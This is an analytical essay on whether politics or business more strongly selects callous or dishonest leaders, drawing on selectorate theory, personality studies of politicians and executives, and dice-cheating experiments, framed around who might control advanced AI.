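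The size of the winning coalition, the group whose support a ruler needs to stay in power, determines the cheapest way to keep its members happy. Suppose a ruler can spend 1,000,000 either on a public good, such as clean water, that is worth 5 to every citizen, or on private favours for supporters. If the ruler needs 100 supporters, each could get favours worth 10,000, so they would prefer the favours. If the ruler needs a million supporters, the favours would be worth only 1 each, so they would prefer clean water. The second ruler would therefore serve the public better even if both rulers had the same character.

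A large selectorate makes the members of a small ruling coalition more loyal. If 100 people out of a million keep the ruler in power, any one of them can easily be left out of the next ruler's coalition, so they have a strong reason to stay loyal even if the country is badly run. In a democracy, the risk of being left out after changing sides is only about one half, so leaders can't count on the same loyalty and have to compete by offering better policies.

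The theory assumes that leaders mainly want to stay in office and that supporters mainly care about what they receive. Under these assumptions, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that civic-mindedness is neither necessary nor sufficient for good policy. The theory is about incentives, but it also implies a selection effect. An autocrat who spends money on the public instead of on key supporters tends to lose power sooner, so the autocrats who last are disproportionately those willing to neglect the public. Low affective empathy should make this neglect easier. It could also hurt autocrats if it made them so cruel that their supporters expected to be the next victims, since they would then have little to lose by backing a rival.

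The evidence for the theory is weaker than its popularity suggests. In their paper *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2006) repeated the book's statistical tests. Coalition size and democracy are strongly correlated in the data, and the book's method attributed all of their shared effect to coalition size. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy in the usual way, most of the important findings disappeared or changed direction. For example, the book found that governments with larger coalitions spend more as a share of national income, with a coefficient of 2.32. The corrected coefficient was −4.47, meaning they spend less.

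This is compatible with democracies treating their citizens better than autocracies do, but it suggests that the cause could be something about democracy other than coalition size, such as a free press or independent courts. If so, Bostrom's proposal to spread ownership of AI companies across the world wouldn't by itself make a chief executive behave like an elected leader, even if it gave them millions of shareholders to please.

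Obedient AI would also be an extreme case for selectorate theory. A ruler who had it would need to please almost no supporters, and so would have no political reason to provide clean water or hand out favours. The ruler's character would then matter far more than it does for the rulers the theory was designed to explain.

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2010) argue that bad governments can also last because their members can block improvements that would eventually cost them their jobs. In a hypothetical example, there are four politicians, listed from most to least competent: Anna, Ben, Carl and Dora. Two govern at a time, currently Carl and Dora, and any change requires the consent of at least one of them.

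Everyone would be better governed if Anna replaced Dora, and Carl would keep his job. But Anna would then agree to replace Carl with Ben, because this would improve the government and she would stay in it. Carl expects this, so he refuses the first change. For the same reason, Dora refuses to let anyone replace Carl. The worst possible government stays in power, even though everyone in the country knows who is competent. If the incumbents had no veto, the voters could choose Anna and Ben.

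The example works only if Carl and Dora value office more than a better government and Anna cannot make a binding promise to keep Carl. Ordinary attachment to a job is enough, without unusual callousness, although someone who cared less about the public would find it easier to refuse.

Democracies do best in this model when circumstances change and the country needs different leaders, a flexibility that unchecked control would remove completely. Egorov told Krietsch Boerner, in *Which Form of Government Is Best?*, that the economists hadn't expected this flexibility to be democracy's main advantage.

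### How much a weak advantage matters at the top

A trait that helps people succeed only slightly can still be noticeably more common at the top, because so few people get there. Suppose that callousness and political success both follow a bell curve in the population and have a weak correlation of 0.1, so that callousness accounts for 1% of the variation in success. Suppose also that the most successful person in every 10,000 becomes a leader.

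1. On a bell curve, the top 1 in 10,000 are those who score more than 3.72 standard deviations above the mean. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and about 2.3% of people score more than 2 standard deviations above the mean.)
2. The average success score of this top group is 3.96. This comes from dividing the height of the bell curve at 3.72, which is about 0.000396, by the 0.0001 of the population above that point.
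3. The group's average callousness is the correlation times its average success, or 0.1 × 3.96 ≈ 0.4 standard deviations above the public's mean.
4. Callousness varies almost as much among leaders as among the public, with a standard deviation of 0.995. To be more than 2 standard deviations above the public's mean, a leader has to be (2 − 0.396) ÷ 0.995 ≈ 1.61 standard deviations above the average leader. About 5% of leaders are.

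The same steps give the results for other correlations.

| Correlation between callousness and success | Leaders' average callousness, in standard deviations | Share of leaders more than 2 above the public's mean |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.40 | 0.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.1, extreme callousness is more than twice as common among leaders as among the public, but about 95% of leaders are not extremely callous. Among 200 leaders we would expect about 11 extreme cases, compared with 5 among 200 ordinary people. At a correlation of 0.3, we would expect about 40 among the leaders. The size of the real correlation therefore matters a great deal, and personality studies are the natural place to look for an estimate.

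How hard it is to reach the top matters less. If only one person in a million became a leader, the share of extreme cases at a correlation of 0.1 would rise from about 5% to 6.5%. So the rarity of one position is not enough reason to think that heads of state are much more callous than founders, or the reverse.

Luck reduces the selection effect. If pure luck accounted for half of the variation in success and the rest worked as before, the correlation would fall from 0.1 to about 0.07, and the share of extreme cases to about 4%. If Amodei's remark about randomness is right, luck would weaken selection among AI company leaders in this way, though it can also affect who succeeds in politics.

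The example also treats the whole path to power as a single filter. Suppose instead that 1 person in 100 stands for office, with a correlation of 0.2 between callousness and standing, and that 1 candidate in 100 wins, with a correlation of −0.1 between callousness and winning because voters prefer caring people. The first stage would raise average callousness by about 0.53 standard deviations, and the second would lower it by about 0.26. Leaders would still be about 0.27 standard deviations more callous than the public, but someone who studied only the voters' choices would conclude that leaders are less callous.

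The most doubtful assumption is that each increase in callousness helps a politician by the same amount. A little callousness might help them dismiss a loyal but useless minister, but extreme callousness might drive away all their allies. In that case, the average leader could be somewhat more callous than the public without many leaders being extremely callous.

### Whether founders pass through the same filters

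Caselli and Morelli predict that politics and business will differ in the ability of the people they attract. When a market is short of good people, their pay rises and attracts more of them. The rewards of political office don't adjust in this way, and bad politicians may even keep those rewards low. We should therefore expect founders to be more able than politicians on average, but we have no reason to expect them to be kinder, since great wealth attracts able people whether or not they care about others. In Besley's terms, founding a company might offer less of the satisfaction of public service, although a founder who expects AI to do enormous good could get plenty of it.

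Founders win power differently from politicians because investors, employees and customers each look for different things. Investors meet founders in person and risk money on them, so they may judge character better than voters do. But they mostly care whether the founder will make them rich or cheat them, so a founder who is honest with investors and indifferent to everyone else could do very well. Employees are more like the broad coalition that a democratic politician needs. Skilled engineers can leave for a competitor, so a founder has to seem like someone worth working for. Customers usually know little about the founder and judge the product.

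Competition between companies can hurt founders whose cruelty drives away good staff, but it can also help those who cut corners when customers can't see the harm.

A chief executive can keep power by pleasing the small group that decides their fate, even at the expense of other shareholders. The book summary site Farnam Street reports that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, two of the creators of selectorate theory, place most publicly traded companies on the dictatorial side of their scale. Porter & Company (2024), an investment newsletter, reprinted the two men's profile of the politics of Hewlett-Packard and its former chief executive Carly Fiorina. Fiorina also ran for president as a Republican, so chief executives and politicians are not entirely separate groups.

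A company still differs from a dictatorship because people can leave it. A chief executive who pleases the board and neglects everyone else will lose customers and staff to competitors, whereas most citizens of a dictatorship can't easily move to another country. The option to leave would offer much less protection against a company with exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

Founders can also be harder to remove than other chief executives. If a founder holds special shares with a majority of the votes, the winning coalition is one person, and the founder has the strongest possible form of the veto that keeps Carl and Dora in power. In a review of research on political selection, Braendle and Stutzer (2017) point out that arrangements that promise better selection often allow less control afterwards. Investors who agree to a founder holding such shares make a similar trade, since they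 must rely almost entirely on having chosen the right founder.

The table shows what each theory implies when we extend it to founders who work in a democracy.

| Theory | Elected leaders compared with founders | Autocrats compared with founders |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek | No clear difference, since neither career normally requires cruelty | Autocrats should be more ruthless, especially those who rose through a repressive system |
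| Caselli and Morelli | Elected leaders should be less able, with no prediction about empathy | No prediction, since the model assumes free elections |
| Besley | Depends on how rents compare with the satisfaction of public service | Autocrats should be worse if their office offers much larger rents |
| Selectorate theory | Elected leaders should serve the public better, because they need more supporters | Both need few supporters, but a founder's customers and staff can leave |
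| Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin | Elected leaders should be easier to replace than founders with a majority of votes | Both can be very hard to replace |

None of these theories gives a good reason to think that elected leaders are more callous than founders. Selectorate theory even suggests that elected leaders will behave better while they still need votes, though this is a prediction about their conduct, which might change once they were secure. The claim that democratic politics selects for callousness more strongly than business does would therefore need evidence that callousness is more strongly correlated with success in politics.

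The case that politics rewards ruthlessness is much stronger for autocrats than for politicians in general. Cruelty can help autocrats rise, neglecting the public can help them stay, and few people can remove them. Anyone who uses the worst dictators to warn about all politicians therefore leaves out the step that most needs defending, which is showing that other politicians face the same incentives.

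Founders in an autocracy may need the ruler's approval to raise money, sell their products and keep their companies, so their success depends partly on loyalty to the ruler. Politicians and founders should then differ less than they do in a democracy, because the ruler influences who rises in both careers.

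## Personality studies of politicians and executives

Testing whether callousness helps people more in politics than in business requires evidence on both careers, but psychologists have collected much more on politics. Most of the political evidence concerns traits associated with low affective empathy, not low affective empathy itself, and much of it comes from people who have only considered a political career.

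### Who wants to run

Some researchers study political selection by asking ordinary people whether they have ever considered standing for office, which they call nascent ambition. Blais and Pruysers (2017) did this with North American students and found more ambition among those who scored higher on narcissism and Machiavellianism. Peterson and Palmer (2019), in *The Dark Triad and nascent political ambition*, also found more ambition among people high in Machiavellianism, and found that these people were more likely to enjoy specific parts of campaigning. Results for psychopathy, the trait closest to callousness, are less consistent, since only some studies find a link with ambition.

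These links imply only a small difference in affective empathy. Suppose would-be candidates are half a standard deviation more narcissistic than the public. Shukla and Upadhyay's correlation of −0.13 would then imply an empathy gap of 0.5 × 0.13, or about 0.07 standard deviations. The same difference in Machiavellianism would imply a gap of 0.5 × 0.29, or about 0.15. Adding the two gaps would overstate the total, because the traits tend to occur together.

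Clifford, Kirkland and Simas (2019) measured empathy directly, which is a better approach. According to the summary in *Too honest and humble to run for office?* (van de Wardt, Bundi and colleagues, 2025), they found that Americans with more dispositional empathy (a general tendency to respond to other people's feelings) had more political ambition and were more likely to run for office. A broad measure like this can mix caring about other people with understanding them, and people who want to be liked may overstate both. Still, the most relevant study found the opposite of the claim that people with little empathy are the ones who go into politics.

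Elections may nevertheless put compassionate people off. Beth Simas, one of the three researchers, also worked on a study described in UC Davis' *UCD Political Science Alumni Beth Simas featured in Public Opinion Quarterly*. In two national samples, people high in empathic concern (compassion for others) were more likely to express ambition for an appointed post than for an elected one. The proposed explanation is that compassion draws people to public service but makes them dislike the nastier parts of campaigning.

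The two results are compatible, because compassionate people could be more interested in public office than average but lose some of that interest when they have to fight an election for it. If so, candidates would be less compassionate than the people who want to govern, but no less compassionate than the public. It's unclear how founders compare, since they don't have to campaign but do have to raise money, fire people and put up with hostile publicity.

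### Who actually runs

In 2022, van de Wardt and colleagues surveyed 11,610 people in Canada, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland. They asked whether people had imagined a political career and also about later steps, since many who imagine one never start. They used the HEXACO personality model, which adds honesty-humility to five more familiar traits. People low in honesty-humility are more willing to manipulate others and bend rules, want money and status more, and think more highly of themselves. Low honesty-humility overlaps heavily with what the dark-triad traits have in common.

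The researchers then estimated how each outcome varied with honesty-humility among people who were otherwise similar in age, education, political interest and so on.

| Outcome | Lowest possible honesty-humility | Highest possible honesty-humility |
|---|---|---|
| Had thought about running | 38% | 13% |
| Felt at least somewhat qualified | 65% | 29% |
| Had been asked to run | 14% | 6% |
| Had run | 21% | 2% |

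Few people score at either extreme of the scale. The chance of having run was only 3 percentage points lower for someone at the 75th percentile than for someone at the 25th. We can convert these figures into a rough difference between candidates and everyone else.

1. A 21% chance is odds of about 0.27 to 1, and a 2% chance is odds of about 0.02 to 1. The odds therefore differ by a factor of about 13 over the six points of the scale.
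2. The natural logarithm of 13 is about 2.57, which is 0.43 for each point.
3. The middle half of respondents spans 1.5 points. On a bell curve, the middle half spans 1.35 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 1.1 points.
4. If candidates and non-candidates both follow bell curves with the same spread, their averages differ by about 0.43 × 1.1, or a little under half a standard deviation.

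That is a considerable difference for a personality trait, about the same size as in the earlier invented example, where callousness had a correlation of 0.2 with standing for office. But people can score low on honesty-humility without being callous. A vain, status-hungry person who would happily exaggerate on a CV can still be upset by other people's suffering. More agreeable people, who in this model are gentler and slower to anger, were also somewhat more likely to have run, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. If anything, the candidates in this survey were self-important but mild, which isn't what most people mean by ruthless.

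Careless answers could also explain part of the result, because some people click through online surveys without reading the questions. Someone who answers at random will average about 4 on a seven-point scale, below the 5.1 average for honesty-humility. Random answerers will also say "yes" too often when asked about unusual experiences, such as running for office. In this survey, 773 respondents, or about 7%, said that they had run, so a few hundred careless respondents could make candidates look less honest than they are.

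This explanation would fit two odd results. People who said they had run also scored lower on extraversion and conscientiousness, even though campaigning takes sociability and sustained effort. Van de Wardt and colleagues offer other explanations, such as that local candidates get little public exposure and that conscientious people dislike the risk of a political career. They also looked into fraudulent responses. Repeating the analysis with people whose candidacy appears in official records would be worthwhile.

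The questionnaire had only four questions per trait, and short questionnaires are less reliable. Random error in a measure usually shrinks real differences rather than creating false ones. If only half of the variation in scores reflects the trait, a true correlation of 0.2 will appear as about 0.14 (0.2 × √0.5). Low reliability is therefore no reason to dismiss a link that still appears, unless careless answering affected both measures at once.

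Schumacher and Zettler (2019) found the opposite among candidates for the Danish parliament, who rated themselves higher in honesty-humility than the general population did. Van de Wardt and colleagues suggest that known politicians may flatter themselves more than anonymous respondents do, or that people low in honesty-humility may be common in local politics but fail to advance beyond it.

These explanations have different implications for heads of state. If the Danish candidates were flattering themselves, national leaders could be as dishonest as the local candidates, or more so. If parties and voters screen out dishonest people as the stakes rise, national leaders could be more honest than the average citizen, even though politics attracts dishonest people at first. Giving sitting politicians another questionnaire can't settle the matter, because the question is whether they answer truthfully.

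Sendinc and Hatemi (2023), in *Do we only have narcissists to choose from?*, used a measure that simply asks people whether they are narcissists. In a large, nationally representative American sample, those who agreed more strongly were more likely to have run for office. But only 29 people in the sample had run, so the margin of error on their average is about 0.36 standard deviations either way (1.96 ÷ √29), and the size of the difference is very uncertain. The question may also pick out people who don't mind calling themselves narcissists.

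Other researchers have persuaded politicians to take part. According to *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025), a German team designed a six-item questionnaire for political elites and gave it to 1,632 candidates in state elections. On average, the candidates reported moderate levels of dark traits, but those who were younger, further to the right or more ideologically extreme reported higher levels. In a British study of 231 local politicians, those with higher Machiavellianism reported more political manoeuvring. Other people rated the performance of 178 of these politicians, but the more Machiavellian ones did not get significantly worse ratings.

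### Ratings from a distance

Presidents and prime ministers rarely fill in personality tests, so researchers usually ask other people to rate them. Smith and colleagues found 40 studies of dark traits in real politicians, and 32 of them relied at least partly on ratings by experts or ordinary people, few of whom had ever met the person they were rating. Half of the 40 studies were about the United States.

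Raters' political views affect how they judge a politician's personality. In four surveys of American voters between 2018 and 2020, strong Democrats and strong Republicans rated the Machiavellianism of the same sitting president. In one comparison, the Democrats' average was 6.50 and the Republicans' was 3.80, although both groups had seen the same public behaviour. Experts know more than voters, but they also have political views and mostly know politicians from the news.

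Using more experts reduces random error but not shared bias. If ten experts make independent errors, the error in their average is about a third of one expert's error (1 ÷ √10). But if all ten dislike the politician's party, averaging their ratings doesn't remove that bias. Some of these studies report good agreement between raters, which shows that the ratings are consistent but not that they are accurate.

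Nai and Toros (2020) used expert ratings to compare the personalities of autocrats and other leaders, covering 157 candidates in 81 elections worldwide between 2016 and 2019. The experts gave higher dark-triad ratings to candidates with autocratic leanings, which fits the argument that cruelty helps people more in autocracies than in democracies. But the experts knew what these candidates had done. If an expert rates someone as callous because they jailed journalists, the rating isn't independent evidence that people who jail journalists have callous personalities. The study also leaves out autocrats who don't hold elections, because it includes only people who stood in one.

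Autocrats might still be more callous, and it would be surprising if they weren't. But we can't tell from the ratings how much more callous they are, or whether these leaders were like that before they had any power.

In *The Electoral Success of Angels and Demons* (2019), Nai also looked at whether dark traits win votes, comparing expert ratings of 122 candidates in 55 national elections with their results. A one-point higher rating for psychopathy went with a vote share about 6% higher, according to Smith and colleagues. Narcissism helped only candidates on the right, and Machiavellianism made no significant difference.

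If the result for psychopathy is right, the final stage of selection doesn't remove callous people and may even favour them, which contradicts the optimistic reading of the Danish study. But experts tend to see a confident front-runner differently from a struggling outsider, and may infer boldness from success. The ratings also came from a shortened questionnaire, which relied on a few items to distinguish callousness from aggressive campaigning.

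Some researchers analyse speeches instead of using raters. One study used first-person pronouns as a sign of narcissism and concluded that four American presidents were more narcissistic than five Australian prime ministers. This method avoids the raters' prejudice but measures something other than narcissism. A president, who is head of state and commander-in-chief, has more occasion to say "I" than a prime minister who speaks for a cabinet, and either may be reading a speech someone else wrote.

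### When boldness counts as psychopathy

The best-known research on presidents started with Rubenzer and Faschingbauer (2004), who asked biographers and other experts to rate every American president from George Washington to George W. Bush on a standard personality questionnaire. Other researchers then estimated darker traits from those answers. Ratings of long-dead presidents are less open to partisan feeling than ratings of current candidates, because few people have much at stake in their reputations.

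Lilienfeld and co-authors (2012) used the ratings of 42 presidents to estimate two parts of psychopathy. Fearless dominance is social boldness combined with a lack of anxiety. Impulsive antisociality is recklessness and disregard for rules. Presidents who were higher in fearless dominance did better overall, and were better at persuading the public and handling crises. Impulsive antisociality was linked to almost no good outcomes, and was associated with impeachment resolutions and poor ratings for character.

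Smith and colleagues report test statistics for these results, such as 6.41 for overall performance and 11.29 for persuading the public. These statistics measure how unlikely the results would be by chance, but not how large the effects are.

The study offers almost no evidence that psychopathy helps presidents unless fearless dominance, or boldness, counts as part of psychopathy. It may not, since a firefighter or a test pilot can be bold and calm under pressure and still care a great deal about other people. Even if it does, the study concerns courage and composure much more than indifference to suffering. Neither part of its psychopathy measure assesses affective empathy.

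Watts and co-authors (2013) did a similar study of narcissism in presidents. Historians tended to rate presidents with more grandiose narcissism, the confident and attention-seeking kind, as more successful. These presidents were also more likely to win the popular vote, behave unethically and face impeachment. Vulnerable narcissism, the defensive and easily hurt kind, was associated with unethical conduct but not with greater success or winning the popular vote. Presidents scored higher in grandiose narcissism than the general population, though this comparison is a little unfair because historians rated only the presidents.

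In two studies covering 19 presidents from 1897 onwards, Harden found that those higher in grandiose narcissism were more likely to start disputes with other countries on their own initiative, and that their wars lasted longer. The three rated most narcissistic, Theodore Roosevelt, Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon, started about half of the disputes.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring harm. If the result holds up, narcissism would be dangerous in someone with unchecked control even if it barely affects empathy, because a leader can start a war out of vanity without being callous. But the experts who rated Johnson knew about Vietnam, and may have rated him as more narcissistic because of it. With only 19 presidents, two or three different ratings could also change the result.

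### Executives

Van de Wardt and colleagues explain their findings with a theory developed for leaders of organisations in general. In this theory, people are drawn to settings that seem to suit them, and recruiters then pick people whose traits seem to suit the job. A company that rewards self-promotion should therefore attract and promote self-promoters just as a political party does, so the theory gives no reason to expect politics to be worse than business.

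Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) pooled earlier research on psychopathy and leadership. People with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, and those who did were slightly less effective. They were also noticeably less likely to lead by inspiring and developing the people under them.

Both of the main links were weak, though even a weak link can matter when very few people reach the top. But Landay and co-authors pooled studies of leadership in general, and most leaders run a team or a department. Founders of giant companies may differ from those leaders as much as a president differs from a local councillor.

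In the most quoted study of executives, Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) assessed corporate professionals in the United States with a clinical checklist for psychopathy, and a small share had very high scores. Newspapers and websites misreported this as showing that about one chief executive in 25 is a psychopath. Companies had picked the participants for management development programmes, so they were not a random sample of managers or chief executives, and the study doesn't give a rate for either group.

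The companies' ratings of high scorers are more interesting but have had much less attention. High scorers were rated well for communication, creativity and strategic thinking, and poorly for teamwork, management skills and accomplishments. Some had evidently impressed the people who decided on promotions more than their work justified. A callous founder could impress investors in the same way, at least until they saw results.

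The Psychologist complains more generally that popular books, including one by Babiak and Hare, have encouraged people to use the word "psychopath" too freely and to imagine psychopaths as a separate species. Callousness comes in degrees, so the share of chief executives who count as psychopaths depends on the cutoff. Two studies with different cutoffs will find different shares even if their executives are identical.

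None of these figures can be compared with those for politicians. The executives' scores come partly from interviews and records, the candidates' from anonymous questionnaires, and the presidents' from historians' ratings. If both groups had been assessed the same way, either might have scored higher.

### The comparison that the claim needs

At least one study has used results from the same tests for politicians and chief executives, but the tests measured ability. Dal Bó and co-authors (2017) linked records of Swedish local and national politicians to their results from military enlistment, when young men took a cognitive test and a psychologist interviewed them to assess their leadership potential. Politicians scored clearly above the population average on both measures, and the advantage remained when the researchers compared people from the same family.

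This makes it hard to believe that people go into politics because they have no better options, at least in one well-run democracy. It is still consistent with Caselli and Morelli's prediction that business attracts even more able people.

The design is more useful here than the result. The men took the tests at about 18, before any of them was a politician or chief executive, so success could not have changed their scores, and they had no reason to fake a caring personality for voters or investors. Almost every man of the same age took the same tests, so researchers could compare politicians and executives with each other and with the public. A similar dataset with a good measure of affective empathy would nearly settle whether politics selects for callousness more than business does. The enlistment interview is not a substitute for that measure, because interviewers looked for qualities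 like persistence and emotional stability, and a callous person can score highly on those.

Testing the central claim requires measuring affective empathy in politicians and company leaders with the same instrument, which none of the studies described here does.

Such a study would also need a fairly large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 390 people in each group (2 × 2.8² ÷ 0.2²). For a difference of 0.4, they would need about 98 in each. The world has only about 200 heads of government at any time, and far fewer people run leading AI companies. Researchers would therefore have to study wider groups, such as members of parliament and founders of large technology companies, and assume that the last few steps to the top select people in the same way in both careers.

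Studies should also compare politicians and executives at similar levels of success. A survey comparing local candidates with billionaire founders would confuse differences between politics and business with differences between modest and enormous success. Ratings by former colleagues would help, since they have seen how someone behaves out of public view, and politicians and executives both have many of them. The colleagues would have to answer anonymously, because few people want to describe a powerful former boss as cruel.

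Until somebody does this, the personality evidence supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw. Politics seems to attract people who are somewhat more self-important and manipulative than average, but the direct evidence on empathy suggests they are also more empathetic. Psychopathy is weakly linked to leadership in organisations, which gives little reason to think business leaders are kinder than politicians.

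### Screening leaders for malevolence

Some people would rather test individual leaders than argue about group averages. The best-known proposal is David Althaus and Tobias Baumann's 2020 essay, *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They use "malevolence" for the mixture of dark traits that makes powerful people most dangerous, and they want researchers to develop measures of it that are hard to manipulate. Institutions could then use them to keep malevolent people out of positions where they could do enormous harm.

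A personality questionnaire that works in anonymous research is nearly useless once a job depends on it, because the people it is meant to catch are good at lying and feel little guilt about doing so. Measures that are harder to fake include confidential reports from many former colleagues, records of past conduct such as court findings, and possibly tests of how someone's brain or body responds to another person's distress. But colleagues can hold grudges, a careful person leaves few records, and a laboratory response may be a poor predictor of how someone will treat millions of strangers.

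Even a fairly good test would make many mistakes, because extremely callous people are rare. If 50 of 1,000 people seeking high office are extremely callous (the 5% from the earlier example), a test that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else would flag 40 callous people and 95 others. About 70% of the people it excluded would therefore be excluded wrongly. But only 10 of the 865 people who passed would be callous, so the callous share would fall from 5% to 1.2%.

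Whether that is acceptable depends on the position. Excluding 95 innocent people from elected office would be outrageous, since it would also deprive voters of their choice. Refusing them one of the few posts with direct control over military AI seems much more reasonable, since governments already deny people security clearances for such posts on much weaker grounds.

If callous people learned to beat the test, so that it caught only 40% of them, 30 of the 885 people who passed would be callous, or 3.4%. Those 30 would include the best deceivers, and they would all be certified as safe to trust.

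A bigger objection is that a ruler who controls the test could use it to disqualify rivals, and psychiatric labels would make this look respectable. Government agencies have profiled foreign leaders since the Second World War, and critics have complained that these profiles are less open and less scrutinized than published research. The American Psychiatric Association forbids its members to comment publicly on the mental health of people they have not examined, a rule that followed a 1964 magazine article in which psychiatrists gave damning opinions of the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. Compulsory testing would meet the requirement for an examination, but it would make the examiner a political target.

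Screening people with a crude measure of psychopathy might exclude bold people who handle crises well, as the research on presidents suggests. It would also miss a warm and sincere fanatic.

Smith and colleagues suggest finding out what the public thinks about compulsory psychiatric or personality evaluations for government posts. Van de Wardt and colleagues mention milder measures, such as integrity tests run by parties, and also describe the alternative view that institutions should hold leaders accountable whatever their personalities. Codes of conduct, audits and whistleblower channels restrain callous leaders without anyone having to identify them. This avoids false positives, and leaders can't evade these measures by interviewing well.

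That argument is strong for ordinary politics, but it weakens as a leader approaches unchecked control, because audits and whistleblowers work only while someone can act on what they find. Screening would have to happen earlier, while someone can still say no. A party can refuse to nominate a candidate, and voters can refuse to elect one. Investors can refuse to fund a founder, but once the founder holds most of the votes in the company, there may be no one with the authority to require a test.

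## Experiments on who seeks power, whom voters choose and what power does to people

Questionnaires depend on people describing themselves honestly, which makes them less reliable for studying dishonesty. Experimenters can instead offer people money for lying, ensure that nobody can catch them, and measure how often they lie. They can also assign power at random, which separates the effects of power from differences in who seeks it. Few of these experiments measure affective empathy, but they test the three filters (who wants power, who wins it and who keeps it) using behaviour instead of self-description.

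### Who wants to work for the government

Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, had 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India, each roll a die 42 times in private and write down the results, with higher numbers earning more money. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but someone who reported mostly fives and sixes almost certainly had. Only 1% of honest students would reach a total of about 173 points, but 34% of the students reported totals that high.

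The students who cheated more were more likely to prefer government jobs. A student whose total was one standard deviation higher was 4.2 percentage points more likely to prefer one. Students who kept more money for themselves instead of giving it to charity were also more likely to prefer government jobs, by about the same amount.

Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses to test whether cheating at dice for small sums predicts misconduct at work. For an earlier study, Hanna and Iqbal Dhaliwal had tracked the nurses' attendance through surprise visits to their health centres over two years. Nurses with dice totals above the median were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent while drawing their pay. Their totals did not predict whether the doctor at the same centre turned up, so the result probably doesn't just reflect badly run health centres.

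Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite in Denmark. They studied 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen, and about 40% of Danish members of parliament have a degree in one of these fields. The students guessed a die roll in their heads, saw the result, and only then reported what they had guessed. They did this 40 times and won money for each correct guess. If Y is the number of correct guesses a student reported, the estimated share of rounds in which the student cheated is

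cheat rate = 6/5 × (Y/40 − 1/6)

Subtracting 1/6 removes the share of guesses an honest student would get right by luck. Multiplying by 6/5 rescales the result so that someone who always cheats scores 1. A student who reported 20 correct guesses would have a cheat rate of 6/5 × (0.5 − 0.167), or 0.4.

Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 36% of the time, and the others cheated 46% of the time. This gap is not big, at about a quarter of the standard deviation in cheat rates (0.39). The Indian result implies a gap in the other direction that is also not big. It is at least 0.17 standard deviations (0.042 ÷ 0.25, assuming half the students wanted government jobs; any other share would make the gap larger).

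Corruption could explain why the two countries differ. A dishonest official can expect more in bribes in India than in Denmark, so office is worth more to dishonest people in India, as in Caselli and Morelli's model. Barfort and colleagues could not test this, because all their students faced the same Danish government. They later ran dice games with 1,091 prospective public employees in ten countries (*Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector*). Participants cheated more in countries with worse reputations for corruption. That fits the explanation, but it would also happen if everyone in those countries cheated more, whatever career they wanted.

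The evidence that pay matters is better. Danish graduates in these fields start on about 5,000 kroner a month less in government than in business, whereas in many developing countries government jobs pay more than private ones. Barfort and colleagues asked the students which sector they would choose under nine different pay gaps. When business paid 20,000 kroner more, the students who still chose government cheated 12 percentage points less than those who chose business. The difference shrank as government pay rose and reversed once government paid at least 10,000 kroner more. Dishonest students were also especially interested in finance, the best-paid option. Differences in how much students gave to charity and whether they ranked pay as a priority accounted for 30% of the original gap in cheating.

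These were answers to hypothetical questions, but they match Besley's prediction that higher pay can attract people who care less about public service. By the end of 2017, 155 of the students had graduated and found work. The gap in their real jobs was almost the same as in their stated preferences, though with so few people it could easily be due to chance.

If this explanation is right, dishonest people go where they can make the most money, whether in government or business. Control of transformative AI would be worth far more than a banking career or an Indian official's bribes, so it could attract dishonest people to whichever sector held it.

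Results from Germany look more like those from Denmark. Friebel, Kosfeld and Thielmann (2019) had police applicants play a game in which one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return. The applicants returned more than people who had not applied. They also spent more of their own money on rewarding and punishing other players to enforce cooperation. Police officers have real power over people, so a study of police applicants is a little more relevant to who seeks power than a study of people who prefer office work.

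But none of these people were trying to become political leaders. Civil servants apply for a post and sit an exam, while politicians have to campaign. Cheating at dice is also not the same as callousness, because the money comes from a research budget. Hanna and Wang's students also played a game in which lying cost another student money, and those who always lied were no keener on government jobs than the others. The low charitable giving of students who wanted government jobs is better evidence of not caring about others, although people have many reasons for keeping their money.

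### Who spends the most to run

An experiment at the University of Konstanz more closely resembled an election. Fehrler, Fischbacher and Schneider (2020), in *Honesty and Self-Selection into Cheap Talk*, randomly made each of 308 people a voter or a politician for 20 rounds. In each round, two politicians in each of two parties spent points to win their party's nomination. A politician who spent 60 points against a rival's 40 had a 60% chance of winning. The two nominees then promised voters a share of 270 points, and the voters chose between them. The winner could hand over any amount of the 270 points, whatever they had promised.

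Every politician, including those who went on to lose the nomination, also had to decide what they would hand over if elected. In real elections, nobody finds out how the losers would have governed.

The politicians who spent more to get nominated broke their promises by more. Each extra 10 points of spending went with a shortfall about 7.5 points larger and about 6 points less for voters. Suppose one politician spends 60 points and would give voters 80, while the rival spends 40 and would give them 120. The first has a 60% chance of being nominated, so voters can expect 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 120 = 96 points from the winner and 104 from the loser. Fehrler and colleagues found that, across the whole experiment, this effect reduced what nominees would give voters by about 9%.

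To test whether big spenders were just recovering their costs, the researchers refunded the spending in about half of the rounds, before the politicians made their promises, and the pattern remained.

Spending explained only about 3% of the variation in how far politicians broke their promises, a correlation of roughly 0.17. That is within the 0.1 to 0.3 range used in the earlier worked example, which made extreme callousness two to nine times as common among leaders as among the public. But the trait here is willingness to break promises for money, and it is correlated with effort to win a nomination rather than success over a whole career.

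This mechanism also applies outside politics. When people win a position by making promises nobody can enforce, those who don't mind breaking promises get more out of it. Fehrler and colleagues mention sales and marketing as other examples. The description fits founders less well when they deal with investors, who can write their terms into a contract and sue, than when they promise the public that they will use advanced AI for everyone's benefit.

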